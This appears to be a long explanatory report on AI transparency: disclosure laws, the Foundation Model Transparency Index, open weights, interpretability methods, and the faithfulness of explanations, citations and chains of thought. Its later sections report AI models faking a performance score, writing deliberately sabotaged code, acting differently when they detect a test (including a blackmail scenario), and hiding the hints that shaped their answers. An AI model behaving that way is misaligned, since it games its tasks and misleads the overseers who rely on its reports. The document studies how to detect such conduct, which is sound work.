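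SB 53, the other law, applies to frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers must publish a report with each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including how much outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers revised to resemble SB 53, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

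| Rule | Public | Business customers | Regulators only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, all general-purpose models | Summary of training content | Capabilities, limits, technical requirements, type and origin of data | Design choices, training process, computing power, energy use and test results, on request |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Little by direct requirement | As above | Risk assessments and serious incidents |
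| California AB 2013 | Summary of training datasets | Nothing further | Nothing further |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework and a report on each model | Nothing further | Safety incidents and summaries of risk from internal use |

The recruiting company benefits most from the second column, because it builds on another company's model and is entitled to know that model's limits. The rejected applicant gets only the information in the first column, and a list of scraped websites does not explain a score. Officials get the most detailed European documents, but only on request.

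### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best measurement of what developers disclose. A foundation model is roughly what the AI Act calls a general-purpose model. This third edition, published in December 2025, scored 13 companies on the flagship models they had chosen or released by about May of that year. Those models are now old, and newer disclosure laws had little time to affect the results.

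The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth a point. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use and effects. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public material with help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. They settled the rest by discussion, then let the companies respond, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

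A company earns a point for disclosing a practice, whether the practice is good or bad. A company that admitted to paying data workers badly could earn the same point as one that disclosed paying them well. The researchers also award some points to a company that says it lacks the information and names the supplier that has it.

The 13 companies scored an average of 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Companies were least open about the properties of their training data, where they earned an average of 15 per cent of the available points and eight earned none. They averaged 26 per cent on computing power. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed what their models had cost to build.

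The average had been 58 in 2024, and much of the 17-point fall the following year came from a change in which developers took part rather than a decline in openness. Five of the developers scored in 2024 were missing in 2025, and the four newcomers scored 14, 14, 26 and 32. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by about 6 points, from roughly 55 to 49.

The 6-point drop has several possible causes. The researchers made many indicators stricter. Of the 100 in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and nine were unchanged. Two of the nine companies, Anthropic and Mistral, also stopped preparing their own reports. That probably lowered their scores, since companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54 points and the others 25. Wan and colleagues do not estimate how much each change contributed, so it is unknown how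 far scores would have fallen on the old indicators.

Part of the decline came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it trained on 1.2 trillion tokens but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Meta still named the type of chip it used but no longer said how many. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024 and 30 per cent in 2025.

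Despite the general decline, IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 and Writer's from 56 to 72 under the stricter indicators. Both companies sell mainly to businesses, which have more reason than consumers to ask where the training data came from.

### Open weights

A developer that releases a model's weights publishes the model itself. Anyone with enough hardware can then run it, test it without asking permission and keep a copy that never changes. If the recruiting company used such a model, an auditor could run last year's applications through the same weights that scored them.

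As with Kimi K2, though, the auditor could not tell from the weights alone how the model treats foreign-sounding names. Publishing a model's weights is therefore a form of disclosure, but it helps with interpretability only when researchers have methods for working out how the weights produce the model's behavior.

Publishing a model's weights does not disclose its training data. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that parameters do not link back to the data by default, so someone with every weight may still be unable to tell whether the training set included a particular book. The AI Act addresses this by requiring providers of open-source models to publish a summary of the training data, even though it exempts many of these models from the documentation duties towards regulators and business customers.

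Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released a model's weights, data and training code, which shows that fuller openness is possible.

In the 2025 index, the five companies with open flagship models averaged 50, and the eight with closed ones averaged 35. Without IBM, the open group's average would be 39, which is hardly different from 35 in such a small sample. Writer scored 72 without releasing its model's weights, while DeepSeek, which did release its weights, scored 32.

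### Reasons for secrecy

Companies most often cite competition as their reason for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said the information was proprietary and withheld "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google argued more specifically that rivals could reconstruct its approach by combining the amount of computing power, the parameter count and a summary of the data.

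That argument is plausible for architecture and training methods at the leading companies. IBM earned every point on data and computing power, which shows that a company can disclose this information and stay in business. But IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and a small model's secrets are probably worth less to a rival than those of GPT-6 Astra. The argument is much weaker for facts like the name of a cloud provider, which would hardly help anybody copy a model.

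Companies are less likely to volunteer copyright as a reason for secrecy. Wan and colleagues observe that lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Authors have no reason to accept this secrecy, however understandable a company's wish to avoid being sued, because they may need the undisclosed facts to find out whether they have a claim. Fear of liability may also explain why companies publish less about risks than about capabilities.

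The risk of misuse is a more serious objection, though its strength depends on what the company would publish. Google warns that people who know the sources of training data could plant harmful text in them. A full list of small websites might increase that risk more than naming a few obvious sources, which would add little. Publishing security practices raises a similar concern, yet eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their weights from theft in enough detail to earn a point.

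Releasing the weights is riskier because nobody can take them back. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and that organisations must apply for access to Mythos. If the weights were public, anyone with the hardware could run the model without those safeguards.

Privacy is a good reason to withhold raw training text and users' conversations, which contain details about real people, but a poor reason to withhold summaries of them. Anthropic has published an analysis based on a million conversations without publishing the conversations. On personal information, AB 2013 requires developers to disclose only whether the training data includes any.

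Most of these objections are to making information public, so developers could still give different groups different levels of access. The public could get a summary, and customers could get a description of the model's known limits. Approved researchers could query the model for free, and auditors could inspect test data or weights in a secure setting, under a duty of confidentiality. In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who can only send queries to a model will miss problems that deeper access would reveal.

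Graded access protects trade secrets fairly well, because an auditor does not compete with the developer. It does less to address copyright concerns, because authors still learn nothing unless the auditor can report its findings. The public also has little reason to rely on an audit if the developer picks the testers, sets their deadline and can veto their report. Developers should therefore use the card to name the testers, describe their access and disclose whether the developer could change their text. In 2025, only five of the 13 companies disclosed which outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks.

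### Where documentation breaks down

A document describes a system at one moment, and developers keep changing their systems. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and corrected it two days later. Some figures had the wrong model's name, and the text gave the wrong setting for the model's best result on one benchmark. To its credit, Anthropic published a list of the changes, which readers of the first version might otherwise never have noticed.

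Whole models are also replaced quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 ten weeks after that. If the recruiting company had studied the June card and then upgraded each time, by mid-November it would have been relying on a document about a model it no longer used. Six of the 13 companies in the index did not disclose how they number and retire versions, which makes such changes harder to follow. The company could protect itself by keeping a few hundred old applications and scoring them again after every upgrade. It would need to do the same after changing its own instructions to the model, because no developer's card can cover those instructions.

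Selective reporting is harder to detect, because every published number may be true. If a developer runs 20 tests for bias and publishes only the 12 that went well, a reader of the card would see no sign of the other eight. In the index, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks. A fixed list of required tests would help, though developers might then train their models to do well on those tests.

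Even complete results can be impossible to verify. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so a high score may mean that the model can solve the problems or that it has seen the answers. Outsiders cannot measure the overlap while the training data is secret. Rost also warns that some models behave differently when they detect a test, which makes results harder to trust. OpenAI's September card has a section on this problem.

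SB 53 partly remedies this by forbidding developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But somebody has to discover the false statement first. If the claim is based on a company's private records, that will usually take an employee who speaks up or an official with the power to demand the records.

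## Interpretability: following what happens inside a model

A system card contains only what its developer chose to test and publish. Someone who could follow the model's workings would not depend on that choice. An auditor, for example, could check directly whether a foreign-sounding name affects an applicant's score, even if no document mentions it. With some models, this check takes a few minutes and no special training.

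### Models that people can read

Suppose the recruiting company replaced its language model with four rules. A clerk applies them in order and stops at the first one that fits.

1. No forklift licence: reject.
2. At least three years' warehouse experience: interview.
3. A reference from a former supervisor: interview.
4. Everyone else: reject.

An applicant has a licence, two years' experience and no reference. The first three rules do not fit, so the clerk applies rule 4 and rejects the application. That trace is the entire computation, and it shows that one more year of experience or a reference would have led to an interview. An auditor can also see that no rule mentions names, though it would still be worth checking whether requiring a reference disadvantages some groups.

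A decision tree arranges the same questions as branches, so each applicant follows one path from the first question to a result. Atakishiyev and colleagues give small decision trees and linear models as the standard examples of models that people can read directly.

A trace of the language model's decision would list billions of multiplications, with no reference to a licence. Using the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, Keller and Eisenmann explain that developers know the goal they trained the model for and the machinery that runs it, but not the procedure the model follows.

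Some researchers try to design networks that are easier to interpret from the start. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, for example, each connection applies a small curve that a person can plot and inspect, whereas a connection in an ordinary network multiplies by a single number. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) reports that Kolmogorov–Arnold networks cost more to train and that nobody has convincingly shown them working at the scale of large language models. Most research therefore starts with a trained model and tries to work out what it does.

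### Separating the features

A trained model's weights stay the same for every input, but its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, change with each token. Researchers look in the activations for signs of what the model is representing.

Early researchers examined individual neurons, the network's basic units, by hand. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers in 2015 and 2016 found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. Others trained small classifiers, known as probes, to detect properties such as sentence length from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it.

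Most neurons are harder to label because they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

When a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, the same activations can have more than one explanation. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts. "Licence" produces the activations (1, 0), "experience" produces (0, 1) and "forklift" produces (0.6, 0.8). If a researcher observes (3, 4), that could be three units of "licence" plus four of "experience", or five units of "forklift" alone. Researchers usually resolve this with a sparse dictionary, which favours explanations that use fewer concepts and so gives "forklift" here. This is reasonable because most concepts are irrelevant to any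 given word, but it can still give the wrong answer.

Nobody knows in advance which concepts a real model represents. Software learns a long list of directions, called features, and describes each set of activations as a weighted sum of these features, with nearly all the weights equal to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many features at once. Researchers then label a feature after reading passages in which it is active.

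*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applied a variant of this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The largest dictionary had 30 million features, and an average of about 235 were active on each token.

### From features to circuits

Researchers trace the circuit that connects active features to see how the model got from one to another, because a list of the features does not show this.

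Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model, in which learned features replace the original neurons in many of the layers. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, in which points represent features and arrows show the influence of one feature on another. An arrow's strength is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, the arrow has a strength of 2. The total input to "say Austin" is the sum of the strengths of all the arrows that reach it.

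The replacement never matches the original exactly, so the graph also contains error nodes, which represent what the features do not capture. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but their size indicates how much is missing. Software then removes the nodes and arrows that contribute least.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original. Researchers test it by suppressing a feature in the original model, or adding one that was absent, and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

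### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model correctly continued with "Austin". It could have reached the same answer either by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then finding the capital of Texas, or by using a direct association between Dallas and Austin learned from its training data.

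The attribution graph contained the two-step route. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas". Features for the word "capital" activated a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital". The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups then both strengthened "say Austin".

The researchers fixed these labels and groups before they intervened, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, "say a capital" weakened and "Texas" was largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.

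Suppression alone is limited evidence, because damage to any part of a model may change what it does. The researchers also pushed features past zero, to a negative multiple of their original activation. Their next experiment is more convincing. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded the features for "California". Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Random damage would be very unlikely to produce the capital of the state whose features they had activated.

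The experiment shows that the model used a representation of the state to choose the city, but it does not rule out other routes. The graph also had direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the shortcut operated alongside the two-step reasoning. The feature labels are also approximate. One of the "Texas" features responds mainly to text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with the question.

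### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the researchers say that even in these cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

Some of the loss comes from the replacement model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest dictionary had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. On a smaller research model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement chose the same next token as the original half the time. They excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80 per cent confidence.

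Researchers leave out more of what influences the result when they make the graph small enough to read. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that the features accounted for all the influence on the result. The score fell to 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27.

For an auditor of hiring software, the method's most serious limitation is that it takes the model's attention as given. Attention is the part of a language model that determines which earlier words affect the current one. The method can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the model drew on that word. If a foreign-sounding name caused the model to give less attention to the applicant's qualifications, the graph could miss the cause of the low score.

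Tracing is also slow. A CV usually has several hundred words, and Anthropic reported in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post about the study, that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of tens of words.

### The strongest results of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which tests hidden intermediate steps on a larger scale. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, needs no dictionary. For each token in the vocabulary, it identifies an activation pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. The researchers found these patterns by measuring how small changes in one layer affect the final layer and averaging the results over 1,000 prompts. Applied to a new text, the lens gives a ranked list of words.

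One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens partway through the layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern and changed nothing else, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this on 50 factual prompts with a known middle step, replacing that step with a random one from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top choice in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are high, because an arbitrary change would hardly ever produce the one answer that fits. The researchers also considered whether the "spider" pattern might contain some of the answer "8". But swapping the middle step took effect in earlier layers than swapping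 the answer, which suggests that the model used the middle step before it had an answer.

The lens can read only a small part of the model's activity, which never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in activation values. That part may still matter more than its size suggests. In a test on 90 prompts, the researchers represented each middle step by another method and split that representation into a part that the lens could read and a remainder. Swapping the readable part redirected the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the readable part fixed.

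Other kinds of processing bypass the readable part. The researchers asked a model to continue passages whose lines had a regular width. The model broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have used some measure of their length, yet almost no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how many characters a line had. An auditor who finds no trace of nationality in the lens therefore cannot conclude that a name had no effect on the score, because the effect could bypass the readable part, as line length did. The lens also handles only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

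*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) breaks a model's own weights into parts instead of using a replacement model. It argues that a replacement model computes differently from the original, which makes it hard to trace a finding back to particular weights or to predict how the original will handle unfamiliar text.

The method splits each table of weights into a sum of very simple tables. Training favours splits in which only a few pieces matter for any one input. To check that the other pieces are unnecessary, the software searches for the combination of removals that would disrupt the model most, and the split passes only if the model still behaves much as before. This is a harder test than removing pieces at random, which could miss a combination that matters.

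The researchers found parts of the model involved in closing brackets and in choosing between words such as "his" and "her". They also changed the model's predictions about emotions by editing its weights by hand. This is closer to ordinary engineering than anything in the Dallas study, but the model had only four layers and 67 million parameters, while Kimi K2 has about 15,000 times as many parameters.

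| Study | Model | Main result | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts tried | Reasons for the model's attention; whatever the features fail to reconstruct |
| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | Swaps redirected the answer in 54 to 70 per cent of trials on 50 two-step prompts | At least 90 per cent of the variance in activations |
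| Bushnaq and colleagues, 2026 | Research model with 67 million parameters | Readable pieces of the weights, and a successful edit by hand | Any test on a model of commercial size |

These percentages measure different things, so they do not show that one method explains more than another. A 70 per cent success rate on two-step questions does not mean that researchers understand 70 per cent of the model. The researchers also knew the middle step of each question beforehand, whereas an auditor looking for an unknown fault would not know which word to swap.

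Barez and colleagues report that, across the field, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour it is supposed to account for. Models often have several routes to the same result, so a circuit can include the main route but miss another that handles unusual cases, which are often what an auditor most wants to know about.

### What a developer, an auditor and an applicant could do with this

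Developers can use these methods to investigate a fault, even when coverage is incomplete. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an example from the company's pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model was asked to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file that contained the score. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false values. The developers could see the edit without a special tool, but the lens gave them some reason to doubt that it was an innocent misunderstanding.

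The lens can also give reason for suspicion when a model's output looks normal. Anthropic's researchers examined a model that colleagues had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the model's responses, but it showed nothing similar for an unmodified model. This comparison makes the result more persuasive, although the researchers already knew which model had been trained to sabotage code.

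An auditor can swap the names on CVs to test a company's claim that names do not affect its model's scores, without tracing any circuits. Access to the model's internals is more valuable when the model may detect the test and behave differently.

In a staged scenario described by Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and found a plan to shut it down and evidence of an executive's affair. It did not blackmail anyone. But "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before it had written anything, and when the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. An auditor who saw only the original output would have recorded a pass. Suppressing them may have disturbed other behaviour too, so the result does not prove what the model would do in a real office, but it is a good reason not to rely on that pass.

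An auditor needs access to a model's activations to do any of this, but a company that rents a model normally receives only its outputs. To study a closed model this way, the auditor needs the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand access. Outsiders can do the work themselves if the model's weights are open. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that draws attribution graphs for popular open models.

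The rejected applicant couldn't use a graph until someone explained it, and researchers need help too. According to *ADAG* (2026), a circuit still takes much work to interpret after researchers have found and verified it. The paper proposes giving part of that work to language models. One model describes what a group of features does, and another helps score the description. This could make tracing much less laborious, but a fluent description can be wrong even when the circuit is right.

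Larger circuits are harder to translate into terms people can understand. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) describes a circuit with 347 nodes and 8,923 connections from a 70-billion-parameter model, and acknowledges that this may be more than a person can follow.

Suppose the developer found that the model did not connect "counterbalance truck certificate", the wording on the applicant's CV, with the forklift licence in the company's criteria. The company could explain this to the applicant in one sentence, and the applicant could ask for a new assessment. The applicant would not need to see the circuit, but someone would have to find the fault, check that it affected this score and write the explanation. Asking the chatbot for its reasons would not replace this work, because the reasons it gives may not reflect how it produced the score.

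### Useful evidence, but not yet assurance

Supporters of this research can point to faults and hidden steps that nobody could have seen from the output alone. These findings are useful even without understanding the whole model, because a developer who finds one real fault can fix it. Doctors similarly used X-rays to find broken bones long before they could image soft tissue well.

Assurance requires more, because an auditor certifying the screening tool would have to say that it is free of a certain kind of fault, even when it processes CVs that nobody has examined. Lindsey and colleagues warn against using their method this way. They think the method would very likely miss the computation that matters for safety, and that finding no problem should reduce suspicion only modestly.

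Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI tool contains a hidden bias, and uses a method that detects such a bias a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 such tools, 20 would be biased. The method would detect five of them and miss the other 15, which would pass along with the 80 unbiased tools. The chance that a tool that passed is biased would therefore be 15 in 95, or about 16 per cent. If the method detected 95 per cent of biases, that chance would fall to about 1 per cent.

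An incomplete method can therefore provide good evidence of a fault but poor evidence that there is none. Researchers who find a suspicious feature can intervene on it and see whether the output changes, but if they find nothing, they have nothing to test. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks, and recommend using these methods alongside behavioural tests.

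Nobody yet knows the detection rate for a fault such as bias against foreign-sounding names. The one-quarter rate used in the calculation is an assumption, and the success rates in published studies come mostly from questions whose hidden step the researchers already knew. To measure the rate, researchers could plant different faults in many models, add some models without planted faults, and give them all to auditors who do not know which are which.

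## Explanations: accounts of an output given after the fact

Most explanations that people receive are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method, or the model itself, explains an output after it has been produced. Unlike tracing a circuit, this doesn't require access to the model's activations or hours of specialist work. The rejected applicant might get a list of the CV phrases that raised or lowered the score, a link to the job advertisement, or a paragraph of reasons from the chatbot. Any of these could be clear and convincing without being faithful to what produced the score.

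### Dividing a score among the phrases in a CV

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a share of the credit for the output. Suppose a screening tool scores each CV from 0 to 1 by how strongly it recommends an interview. One CV contains the phrases "forklift licence" (A) and "two years in a warehouse" (B), and the company runs the CV through the tool with and without each phrase.

| Phrases in the CV | Score |
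|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| A only | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The simplest method is to delete one phrase at a time from the full CV. Deleting A lowers the score by 0.6, and deleting B lowers it by 0.4. The drops add up to 1.0, but the two phrases together raised the score by only 0.7. The method counts part of the rise twice because that part occurs only when both phrases are present. *llmSHAP* (2025), which adapts feature attribution to language models, calls single deletions limited in scope and uses Shapley values instead.

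The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here, a phrase's credit is the average amount it adds to the score across every order in which someone could add the phrases to the CV. Phrase A raises the score by 0.3 if it comes first (from 0.2 to 0.5) and by 0.6 if it comes second (from 0.3 to 0.9), so its credit is 0.45. B adds 0.1 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so its credit is 0.25. The two credits add up to the full rise of 0.7.

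On their own, A adds 0.3 and B adds 0.1. The other 0.3 appears only when the phrases occur together, and the method gives half of it to each. This rule divides credit fairly, but it may not match anything the tool does. For example, the tool might give warehouse experience extra weight only after it has found a licence, and the credits would not show this.

Each extra phrase doubles the number of versions of the CV the company has to run. Ten phrases need 1,024 versions and 20 need more than a million, so software usually estimates the credits from a sample of versions. In *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Yu and colleagues (2025) list the amount of computation and the choice of how to remove a feature among the method's difficulties.

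Shapley values suit a language model best when its output is a single number. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applies them to a measure of risk that a model produces from financial text, to show how much each part of the text contributed to the measure. The recruiting company could apply them directly to its score out of 100, but not to the rejection email, because the email is text.

### Why the method fits generated text poorly

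Suppose the applicant asks why the email says "we chose candidates with more experience". Someone has to decide which part of the email to explain before calculating any credits. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, describes how to calculate separate Shapley values for each output token. With 50 phrases in the CV and 150 tokens in the email, this method would produce 7,500 credits.

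Many of those credits would also mislead the applicant, because each token depends on the text before it. After "We regret that we cannot", the next word will probably be "offer" whatever the CV contains. The CV would get almost no credit for "offer", even if it caused the email to begin with "We regret". *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* reports results only for one-token answers, such as yes or no, partly because combining the scores for longer text would need further study.

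The applicant probably cares about a claim, which a model can word in many ways. The company could use a classifier to detect whether each version of the email contains the claim, much as the method for prompt counterfactuals does. The credits would then depend on the classifier's output as well as the model's behaviour.

Credits also depend on the alternative with which the original CV is compared. Deleting "forklift licence" shows how the tool scores a CV that doesn't mention a licence. The company could instead replace the phrase with "no forklift licence". If the score were then 0.1 with or without the warehouse experience, the same calculation would give A a credit of 0.6 and B a credit of 0.2. Both results are correct, but the first is based on CVs that omit the licence and the second on CVs that say the applicant doesn't have one.

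*llmSHAP* points out that random sampling can break some of the rules that Shapley values normally satisfy, because a model's answers vary between runs. Suppose the company runs the CV with only A twice, and gets 0.5 when it calculates A's credit but 0.6 when it calculates B's. A's credit is still 0.45, but B's falls to 0.2, so the two no longer add up to the rise of 0.7. The remedy is to average many runs of each version, but twenty runs of each of the 1,024 versions would mean 20,480 runs to explain one applicant's result.

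A company can still make an honest statement with this method if it sets these choices in advance and reports them. For example, an auditor with access to the tool can check the claim that "deleting this phrase lowers the average score over 20 runs by 12 points."

### What a citation shows

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt, and the model writes a reply that cites them. A citation may only show that a document agrees with the answer, even though it looks like an explanation of where the answer came from.

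*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model writing that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The model learned this fact in training, so it can write the answer first and then attach a document that contains the same fact. The citation is correct because the document supports the claim, but unfaithful because the answer did not depend on the document. The model might also cite a document that only mentions Berlin, in which case the citation is incorrect as well.

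Language models fairly often cite sources they did not use. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tested a language model and three search agents that developers had built from it by rewarding correct answers. On questions based on Wikipedia, roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful. The agents did no better than the original model, and one did slightly worse. This is unsurprising, since the reward for a correct answer is the same whether or not the model used the source it cites.

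A reader who only wants to know the capital of Germany needs a correct citation, meaning one that supports the answer, and can check it by opening the document. To learn why the system gave that answer, the reader needs a faithful citation, meaning one to a document the system actually used. Checking this requires removing the document and seeing whether the answer changes. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the citation was unfaithful, because a model that can get the answer from two sources might give the same reply without one of them.

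In the recruitment case, the chatbot might tell the applicant that the job requires a forklift licence and link to the advertisement. The applicant can confirm that the company asked for a licence. But the advertisement went online before the applicant applied, so it cannot be evidence of how the tool treated the CV.

### The model's own account

A chatbot asked for its reasons answers in ordinary language, which is easier to read than a table of credits. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call such accounts highly plausible but questionably faithful. Besides the model's lack of information about its own decisions, they give two reasons for doubt. Asking for an explanation can change the decision, and models tend to agree with users and make things up, which can produce a coherent account of something that never happened.

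Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku used parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, and another worked out its last digit exactly. The estimate only had to narrow the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, because only one of them ends in 5. Together, the paths gave 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. This explanation is clear, gives the right answer and would help a child check the sum, but it does not describe what the model did. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic.

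Anthropic also traced explanations that the model wrote before its answer. When the model calculated the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched the trace, which contained features for the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation that the researchers could not find in the trace. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer. The missing calculation is weaker evidence of an inaccurate explanation than the mismatch over 36 + 59, because the tracing method misses much of what the model does.

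A chain of thought has one advantage over an explanation written later, which is that the model generates it before the answer, so it can affect that answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this by inserting sentences into the chains of thought of three open models. They used 50 requests with a predictable item in the answer. For example, more than 99 per cent of lists of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century included Einstein. They inserted instructions to leave the item out, either for an absurd reason, such as hatred of humans, or for a mild one, such as pseudoscientists' use of Einstein's name.

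After the absurd reason, DeepSeek-R1 still included the item 26 per cent of the time, and two Qwen models did so about 8 per cent of the time, so the chain of thought had changed the answers. The researchers then asked the models why they had left the item out. DeepSeek-R1 gave the absurd reason 5 per cent of the time, and the Qwen models gave it 18 and 1 per cent of the time. For the mild reasons, the rates were 35, 71 and 14 per cent respectively. The models often gave a respectable reason instead, such as covering different fields.

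Because the researchers wrote the reasons, the experiment cannot show how often models misreport reasons the models produced themselves. Its advantage is that the cause of the omission is known. Like someone asking about Einstein, an applicant who asks the chatbot "why?" after the decision may get a reason that appears nowhere in the chain of thought.

### Planting a hint

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers need to know at least one thing that affected the answer. Most studies introduce that influence themselves, as *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) did with 12 open-weight models.

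1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the researcher records its choice.
2. The model gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option. One hint states that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. If the model switches to that option, the researcher counts the hint as the cause.
4. In those cases only, another language model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it presents the answer as depending on the hint.

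The faithfulness rate is the share of answers changed by a hint in which the model acknowledges the hint in its chain of thought. If a hint changes 100 answers and the model acknowledges it in 40, the rate is 40 per cent. A wrong answer still counts as faithful if the model writes that it followed the hint.

Young adapted the test from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones. They also trained models in settings where using a hint earned an undeserved reward. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

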